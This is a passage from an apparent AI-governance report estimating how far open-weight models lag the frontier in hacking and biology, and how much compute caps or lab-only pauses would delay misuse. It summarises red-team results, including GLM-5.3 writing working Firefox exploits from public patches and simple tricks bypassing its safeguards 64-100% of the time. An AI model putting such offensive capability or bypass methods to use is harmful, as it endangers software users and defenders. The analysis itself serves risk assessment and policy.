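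Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms. People downloaded the model from its main page about 410,000 times in one month. By delaying the release, Z.ai showed that an open-weight developer can recognise a dangerous capability and give some defenders a head start, but the two-week delay was much shorter than the months that Anthropic's partners had with Mythos Preview.

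In the model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai compares the model with several others. CyberGym measures how often a model finds a flaw, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure its ability to exploit one.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
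| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 narrowly beat the best closed models on CyberGym, which measures how well models find flaws. But on ExploitGym, which measures how well they turn flaws into working exploits, it solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker has to do both, so CyberGym results alone understate how far open-weight models trail.

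Z.ai adjusted the time limits on ExploitGym for how fast each model usually runs, which favoured GLM-5.3 over the slower Kimi K3. An attacker who didn't mind waiting would see a smaller difference between the two.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. All the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains an existing model on examples and practice tasks. Z.ai wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company increased this training. A pause only on training new base models would therefore not have prevented GLM-5.3.

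Outside testers have confirmed much of this. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the fix reaches users, so attackers can study the code to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six recent versions of Firefox and built a working attack on each for about $1,000 of computing. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

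### Whether an open-weight model has matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic thinks the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has nearly matched Mythos Preview in cyber capabilities. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the results as close but not equal. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger of a free rival, but also in not exaggerating how good that rival is.

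Published scores on ExploitBench fit this description. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, just below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. However, Z.ai counted anything the model achieved in any of several runs, which raises the score. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai reported 24.4% and CAISI measured 21.4%, so GLM-5.3 would probably score a few points lower in a CAISI test.

The evidence that open-weight models match closed ones is weaker for long, multi-stage attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 such attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but still below those of the leading closed models.

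If GLM-5.3 counts as a match for Mythos Preview in writing exploits, the lag was a little over four months between the two announcements, or less than five months from Mythos Preview's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and by that standard the first arrived less than three months later.

Barry and Jaeho Lee reported a longer lag in October, of six to seven months. It comes from a version of Epoch's index that includes only hacking tests, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. By that estimate, GLM-5.3, released in August, matched the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The index covers more kinds of hacking than exploit writing, which may be why GLM-5.3 did less well on it. The result doesn't show that the lag has grown since UK AISI's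 estimate of four to seven months, because the two groups used different tests.

### Biology

Nobody seems to have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in biology. The closest estimate comes from SaferAI, which, according to The Next Web, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. That estimate doesn't separate biology from hacking.

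In OpenAI's worst-case study, a specially trained version of gpt-oss matched o3 on some biology tests and did worse on others. OpenAI had released o3 nearly four months before gpt-oss, so the lag in 2025 was roughly four months on the tests where gpt-oss matched o3 and longer on those where it did worse. But this is one pair of models from more than a year ago, and most open-weight models don't get such training.

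We can't infer the lag in biology from the figures for hacking, and UK AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. A model can practise on thousands of software flaws and learn from each success because a computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works. Checking advice about a failed experiment may take days of laboratory work, so GLM-5.3's rapid improvement through post-training might be hard to repeat in biology, which would make the lag there longer.

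The lag in biology could also be shorter, since much of biology is in published papers that every developer can use. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5%, not far below GPT-5.5's 79.0%. On ExploitBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5. Researchers could find out by running laboratory troubleshooting tests on open-weight and closed models of different ages, as UK AISI did with hacking tests.

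### Unreleased models and unpublished weights

Published lags start on the day a developer releases or announces a closed model, which by then has existed for some time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026. If so, GLM-5.3's lag is about six months rather than four when counted from the end of training. Epoch also notes that its estimates may be too short because leading companies don't always release their best models.

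If only the frontier labs paused training, they would still have unreleased models. Rivals would therefore have further to go than the published lag suggests, and they would have less to copy unless the labs released those models during the pause.

The starting date may hardly matter to criminals. CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with their outer safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude models with safeguards. A criminal who couldn't get a closed model to help would get the capability only when an open-weight model reached it, however long the closed model had existed. For that person, a pause can change only the date of the open-weight release.

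That date also depends on whether the developer wants to publish the weights. Meta released the weights of its Llama models but sells Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026, only through an interface. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, a level closed models had first reached in February. If Meta had published its weights, open-weight models would have trailed the frontier by about two months that April. They trailed by about five, because the best model people could download was Kimi K2.6.

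Chinese companies make the same choice. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in 2025, but traeai lists the newer Qwen 3.8 Max among the open-weight models. If Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all stopped publishing the weights of their best models, the open-weight lag would grow every month even if the companies stayed as close to the frontier as before. Past lags can't predict such a decision, which might depend on profits, Chinese policy or how dangerous the next model turns out to be.

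### A lag that grows and shrinks

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag follows a cycle. A frontier company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, other developers work out what it did, and the gap shrinks until the next jump. They divide the history of language models into three periods. For each period, they combine four benchmarks into one score, scaled so that the period's best model gets 100.

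The first period began with ChatGPT. In the summer of 2023, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models didn't pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. The second period began in September 2024 with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek's first R1 was 12.1 points behind it, and an updated R1 caught up in May 2025, after 8.5 months. The third period began in November 2025 with Opus 4.5, which could work reliably as an agent on long tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight developers need to catch up has halved with each period.

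Three periods are very little evidence for a rule, and the last figure depends on which model is used as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out soon after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues started with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which is less than 8.5 months but more than half of it. The benchmarks are also mostly public. Kimi K3 scored higher on them than Claude Fable 5, yet Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

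The cycle helps explain why studies disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. UK AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Studies tend to find a growing lag if they start just after open-weight developers have caught up, and a shrinking lag if they start just after the frontier has jumped ahead.

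It also means that a lag measured today mostly describes older jumps in capability, because researchers can only time a catch-up once an open-weight model has reached the closed model's level. Nobody can yet say how long open-weight developers will take to match the closed models of autumn 2026.

### If the frontier stood still

All these studies measured how far open-weight models trailed while frontier models kept improving. With a six-month lag, open-weight developers would catch up six months into a pause only if they kept progressing at their present pace.

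Suppose the frontier gains one point a month on some index and open-weight models stay six points behind, a lag of six months. Then the frontier stops advancing. If open-weight developers make all their progress through their own research and computing power, they keep gaining a point a month and catch up in six months. If half of their progress depends on the leaders' newest models, for example through distillation, they slow to half a point a month and need a year. The lag before the pause is six months in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which case is right.

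The frontier has nearly stood still once. Cloutier and colleagues point out that the best closed models didn't improve much on GPT-4 until the autumn of 2024, because OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster. On Epoch's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 129. The best open-weight models kept improving even so, rising over roughly the same time from 113 (Llama 2, July 2023) to 133 (DeepSeek-V3, December 2024).

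Open-weight developers started far behind, where progress was easier, and they had help from Meta's computing power that they might not get again. Epoch estimates that Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Today's leading open-weight developers have far less computing power than the frontier companies. If the frontier stopped now, their speed in catching up would depend much more on how quickly better methods reduce the compute they need.

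## How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

A developer with a hundredth of the compute used to train a dangerous model can match that model once better methods and data have cut the compute required by a factor of 100. Estimates of how long that takes range from about one year to more than four. The pace matters under both a labs-only pause and a worldwide compute cap, since neither would stop everyone from working on better methods.

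### Catching up and moving ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of better methods. More developers can reach a given capability (the access effect), and each developer can achieve more with the same compute (the performance effect). The companies with the most compute are usually the first to turn better methods into new capabilities, so they can stay ahead while their older capabilities spread.

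Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, makes a related distinction between catch-up and frontier algorithmic progress in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. It determines how quickly that capability spreads, so it matters most for misuse once some model has the capability. Frontier progress is how much better the best models get for a given amount of compute. It matters for capabilities that no model has yet, especially under a compute cap, when leading developers can't use more chips.

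Catch-up is easier to measure because researchers only need each model's release date, test scores and training compute. To measure progress at the frontier, they would have to know how well an old method would have worked with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually guess by extrapolating from small training runs.

The two rates can differ a lot. Followers know their goal is achievable and can distil an existing model, which should help them catch up faster.

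### Two studies led by Anson Ho

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance falls to about a third each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho's team at Epoch AI. The team fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating how well each one predicted text to its size, its amount of training data and its date. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

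This figure is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and the data end before the first reasoning models. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho called this "clearly false" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued that the error could be large in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

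Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and tried to separate the effect of methods from that of compute. They first combined 1,324 test results into a single capability score for each of 179 models. Then they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta had trained each generation's models in the same way, so differences in capability within a generation should come from compute alone.

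The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

However, the estimate of k depends on just 12 models. Using only Llama 2 gives a rate of 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the rate could be anywhere from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

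### Scher's fitted lines

Scher measured catch-up directly, using models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, he listed every model that had reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model that had reached it. He then plotted their compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a line, whose slope gives the yearly rate of decline. At a score of 20, for example, eight models qualified, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, and the compute requirement fell by a factor of 8.6 a year.

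The twelve slopes range from 2× to about 30,000× a year, but seven are between 8× and 26×, and the median is 16×. An average weighted toward levels with more models is almost 60×, because a few extreme slopes raise it.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 40 a year. But part of that saving came from using more compute to run the model, because the newer model, though smaller, reasons at length before it answers.

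One reader thought two inefficient models had distorted Scher's results. Meta and xAI had used enormous amounts of compute on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, supposedly to make up for poor methods. If the first model to reach a score used far more compute than it needed, the next one makes methods appear to have improved more than they have. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after Grok 3. It reached the same score level with much less compute, but training methods had not improved that much in a week.

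Scher removed both models and recalculated. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The reader accepted that the two models didn't account for the result, but still thought the rates were too high because developers increasingly train for the tests, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models score higher partly by computing for longer when people use them. The reader agreed with Scher that 3× was too low.

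Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, somebody would reach a score of 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% range of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The sceptical reader disagreed more with Scher's method than with his forecast, and predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth of what DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

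The prediction's date has passed, but nobody seems to have published whether it came true. Many models have overtaken V3.2-Exp, which has dropped from tenth of 142 models to joint 100th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. But the prediction was about how little compute the most efficient of them needed, which the ranking doesn't measure.

### Choosing a rate

After reviewing the published estimates, Ho estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, but suggested that this answer might vary from day to day. The estimate covers both pre-training and post-training. Ho thought it unlikely that the different methods had all found rapid progress by coincidence. A comparison of two OpenAI models also supports rapid progress, though at a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b did much better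 than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test after a similar amount of training compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the core methods have improved much more slowly. It estimates that better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and one correction to how developers scaled it up.

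The essay uses nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, as a check. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay suggests that 6× of this may have come from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, by a combined 40× in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess by someone who describes himself as far from an expert, and it concerns a very weak model by today's standards.

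Compute savings matter for misuse whether they come from better algorithms or better data, as long as other developers can get them. This favors the broader estimates by Scher and Ho. But Scher's index consists of popular benchmarks, and the earlier comparison of public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers look stronger on those than on unfamiliar tasks. Ho's 10× therefore seems a sensible middle value, though 3× is quite possible.

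### From 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴

Suppose a company trains the first model with a dangerous capability using 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a realistic amount, since the largest training runs had probably exceeded it by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The compute needed to match the model falls to C after t years, where

t = log(10²⁶ / C) / log(g)

and g is the yearly factor. The table shows how long it takes to fall to a tenth and to a hundredth of the original amount.

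| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20× | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, a developer with a hundredth of the original compute has to wait more than four years to reach it. At 60× a year, the wait is just over one year. These times assume the developer has the best methods available and buys no extra chips. A developer without the leaders' data or expertise would need longer, and one adding chips would need less time.

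### What happens to a fixed legal limit

The Sanders–Casar bill would set its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls 10× a year, a developer who obeyed the limit could reach that capability after one year. At 3× a year it would take about two years, and at 60× about seven months.

A regulator who wanted to keep the capability out of reach would have to lower the compute limit as fast as methods improved. At 10× a year, the limit would fall from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in two years, which would forbid training even a small model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It would also be hard to write a timetable into the law in advance, because over two years the limit would have to fall ninefold if methods improved 3× a year, but 3,600-fold if they improved 60× a year.

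Lowering the legal limit also doesn't stop people from training in secret on small clusters of chips. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

MIRI based the 16-chip limit in its draft treaty on a threefold yearly fall. If the compute requirement instead fell tenfold a year, fewer than two H100s could do after one year what 16 could do at the start, and a single chip would be enough after about 14 months. At Scher's figure of 20× a year, a single chip would be enough after about 11 months.

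### Gains that depend on growing compute

All these estimates cover years when companies were rapidly buying more chips. The compute used for the largest models grew about fivefold a year, and some of the apparent progress in methods may have resulted from that growth.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had reduced the compute needed for training. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings. The 2024 study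 had estimated a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

In experiments with models of different sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the amount of compute used in large training runs in 2023 suggests that switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

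The other large improvement was correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. This reduced the compute needed by a further 3.7× at that scale. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The two large improvements account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale.

Ho, discussing the same research, gives a rate of 2.23× a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP. Both figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. Ho points out that the pattern might change over the five orders of magnitude between 10¹⁸ and 10²³. The experiments also didn't include tests of better training data or post-training.

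If the finding holds at larger scales, developers could seem to make steady progress without inventing anything. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times more compute in a 2025-sized training run than in a 2018-sized one. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then only increased the size of its training runs would appear to have made its methods ten times more efficient by 2025. If a pause stopped training runs from growing, this apparent progress would stop too.

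The gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers would also offer little help to a follower trying to match a modern model, because today's frontier models already use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues show how the measured gain depends on the baseline, using mixture-of-experts models, a kind of Transformer that uses only part of its network for each word. As these models get bigger, their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but they save only a constant factor of two compared with an ordinary Transformer.

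This is a strong reason not to assume that the 3× rate from 2012–2023 would continue during a pause. It is a weaker objection to Scher's estimate, because the leading models from 2023 to 2025 were already Transformers, so something else must have reduced the compute needed to train them. Ho thinks much of the reduction came from better data, such as carefully filtered text, synthetic examples and practice tasks aimed at particular skills. As evidence, Ho notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 also came entirely from post-training.

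*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for a similar effect in newer models by testing whether extra compute improved scores more in later periods than in late 2022 and 2023. The estimates were all slightly higher for the later periods, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so the effect could be small or absent.

### If compute stopped growing

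Researchers also need compute to discover better methods. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones. Some good ideas may also look useless until someone tries them at large scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this. They measured progress by the time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, they grow as follows:

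growth in time horizon = s × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Here s is the benefit of extra effective compute, and r is how strongly growth in experiments speeds up progress in methods. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

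A worldwide compute cap would work differently because it would limit individual training runs but not the total number of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for r. At that value, if training compute stopped growing but experimental compute didn't, time horizons would grow at about half their earlier rate (0.95/1.95). The fraction is roughly a third in a version of their model that also treats researchers' labour as an input.

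The Rosetta Stone estimates lead to a similar answer. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They attributed about 0.3 of those points to better methods and data. A cap on training compute might therefore leave about half of normal progress in place, although the 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

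Limiting the supply of chips would slow progress more, because it would eventually stop experimental compute from growing too. In the model, progress then becomes slower and slower without stopping. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods have been improving 3.5× a year. If each year's research after a freeze added a constant amount of efficiency instead of multiplying what is already there, methods would be 2.3 times as efficient after one year, 3.5 after two and 6 after four. At the old pace, they would be 150 times as efficient after four years.

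Researchers might also adapt to a freeze. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which methods help only developers whose training runs keep growing, so capabilities stop improving once compute stops growing. But it adds that a long shortage of compute might lead people to develop better methods for small runs, as university researchers already do. Those methods would be the most useful to someone with a small, hidden cluster.

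None of this would slow open-weight developers much during a labs-only pause. They could keep buying chips, running larger experiments and benefiting from methods that work better at scale. They also still have far less compute than the leaders, so they could keep scaling up for years.

### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute limits research and a shortage of researchers does not, which rules out AI greatly speeding up research. The best evidence on this comes from a small METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

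METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3× to 3×. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, and saw nothing that would obviously prevent research from speeding up further over the next year.

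The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the details, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

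Still, the result is some evidence against the view that progress speeds up only when compute does. If a cap on training removed half of normal progress and AI doubled the speed of what remained, the frontier would advance about as fast as it did before October 2025. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. METR's finding about training compute also doesn't show whether Anthropic was using more compute for experiments.

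AI agents may be less useful where people have already found the easy improvements. In July, METR (2026) reported a preliminary test on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. By then, each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on runs by AI agents and estimated their "expenditure horizon", its measure of their research ability, at $0 to $3,000. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview achieved its 52-fold speedup on code that Anthropic hadn't optimised beforehand.

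The gains from adding AI researchers may also be limited. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results. They would also have to share the available chips for their experiments.

Whether AI-run research would help open-weight developers much depends on who has the best models for doing it. In a labs-only pause, Anthropic and OpenAI might keep their strongest models and any new methods to themselves. Developers behind them would then have to rely on open-weight models and whatever closed models remained on sale. Under a worldwide compute cap, the leaders would have a strong reason to use their models to reduce the compute needed for training, because they couldn't do larger training runs.

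A government would find this hard to stop. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. He adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the same research.

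## How many months a pause would delay misuse

We can use the open-weight lag and the rate of algorithmic progress to estimate how long a pause would keep a new dangerous capability out of open-weight models. The calculation below is this report's own illustration. It uses round numbers and leaves a lot out, so it is better for comparing kinds of pause than for predicting dates.

Suppose the best closed models would reach the capability T months from now, and open-weight models would follow L months later. Without a pause, people could download a model with the capability after T + L months.

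Now suppose the frontier stops today and never restarts. Open-weight developers still need L months to reach the level of today's best closed models. They then have T months' worth of progress left to make, but it takes them s times as long as it would have without the pause. The capability arrives after L + sT months, so

delay = (L + sT) − (T + L) = (s − 1)T

The examples use T = 12 months and L = 6 months. The value of L is close to the lag in hacking, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts at six to seven months. The value of T is arbitrary, because nobody knows how far away any particular capability is.

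### Capabilities already on their way

The length of the delay doesn't depend on L, because open-weight developers have to close the same gap with or without a pause. But L determines which capabilities a pause comes too late to stop.

A pause at the frontier doesn't delay misuse of a capability that an open-weight model already has. It also doesn't delay misuse of a capability that only closed models have, because open-weight models would catch up when they would have anyway. For example, if open-weight models trail closed models by about six months and a closed model reached the capability two months before the pause, open-weight models would match it about four months into the pause.

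The best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). With a six-month lag, open-weight models are therefore about seven points behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had been released by early November 2026, so we could expect an open-weight equivalent around May 2027 even if every frontier lab paused immediately.

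To prevent that, governments would have to restrict the followers too, either by capping training compute below what the followers need or by banning the release of weights. A cap at the frontier's present level of compute wouldn't stop open-weight developers, because they use less than the leaders.

### If only the leading labs stop

In a labs-only pause, s depends on how much the followers rely on the leaders. If the followers don't rely on the leaders at all, s is 1 and the capability becomes downloadable after 18 months, with or without the pause. If s is 1.5, it becomes downloadable after 24 months, a delay of six months. If half of the followers' progress comes from the leaders, s is 2 and the delay is 12 months.

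Nobody has measured s, but the economist Li Gan has modelled the same problem for a follower country chasing a leader. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped. Catching up therefore takes longer than the original lead:

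catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. Gan assumes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, so u is about 3.9 and 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. Once the follower reaches the level where the leader stopped, it progresses only through its own research, at about a fifth of its previous speed, so s is about 5. With T = 12, the capability would arrive after about 71 months, a delay of more than four years.

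This result depends heavily on the assumed catch-up time, a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts advanced AI. If the follower needed seven months to catch up instead of 12, the formula would give an s of about 1.4 and a delay of five or six months. The calculation also assumes that the follower's research speed stays constant. In a fuller version of the model, where compute grows and AI speeds up research, Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

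So a labs-only pause might delay the capability by anywhere from zero to several years. The followers' progress while GPT-4 was the best model suggests s is below 5, though they had more room to improve then.

### If nobody may use more compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Suppose governments set that limit at what the largest runs use today. Effective compute normally grows each year by the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Under the cap, the frontier has only the growth in efficiency. Because the two factors multiply, we compare their logarithms:

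s = ln(compute growth × algorithmic growth) / ln(algorithmic growth during the pause)

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year. If a pause stopped the growth in training compute, algorithmic progress alone would take ln 15 / ln 3, or about 2.5 years, to produce the same 15-fold gain. A capability that closed models would normally reach in 12 months would then take almost 30 months.

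The table compares lasting pauses, in months from the start.

| Pause | First closed model | First open-weight model | Delay | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | – | 6 |
| Labs-only, s = 1 | never | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Labs-only, s = 1.5 | never | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Labs-only, s = 2 | never | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Worldwide cap, algorithmic progress 10× a year | 20 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| Worldwide cap, algorithmic progress 3× a year | 30 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
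| Worldwide cap, algorithmic progress falls from 3× to 1.5× | 80 | 86 | 68 | 6 |

A compute cap removes a smaller share of total progress when algorithms improve faster. If algorithms improve 3× a year, growth in compute accounts for 59% of the yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10× a year, it accounts for 41%, and developers keep the other 59% under the cap. Across Ho's range of 2× to 50× a year, the delay falls from 28 months to five.

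These rates come mostly from studies of how quickly developers match existing models, but the formula requires the rate at which the frontier advances. Ho and colleagues' estimate for frontier models, about 6× a year, gives a delay of 11 months.

Growth in compute could also slow without a cap, in which case a cap would reduce it by less. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their useful limit of about nine months around 2027. If training compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, the delays in the last three rows would be about 7, 15 and 61 months.

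### Whether a cap would also slow research

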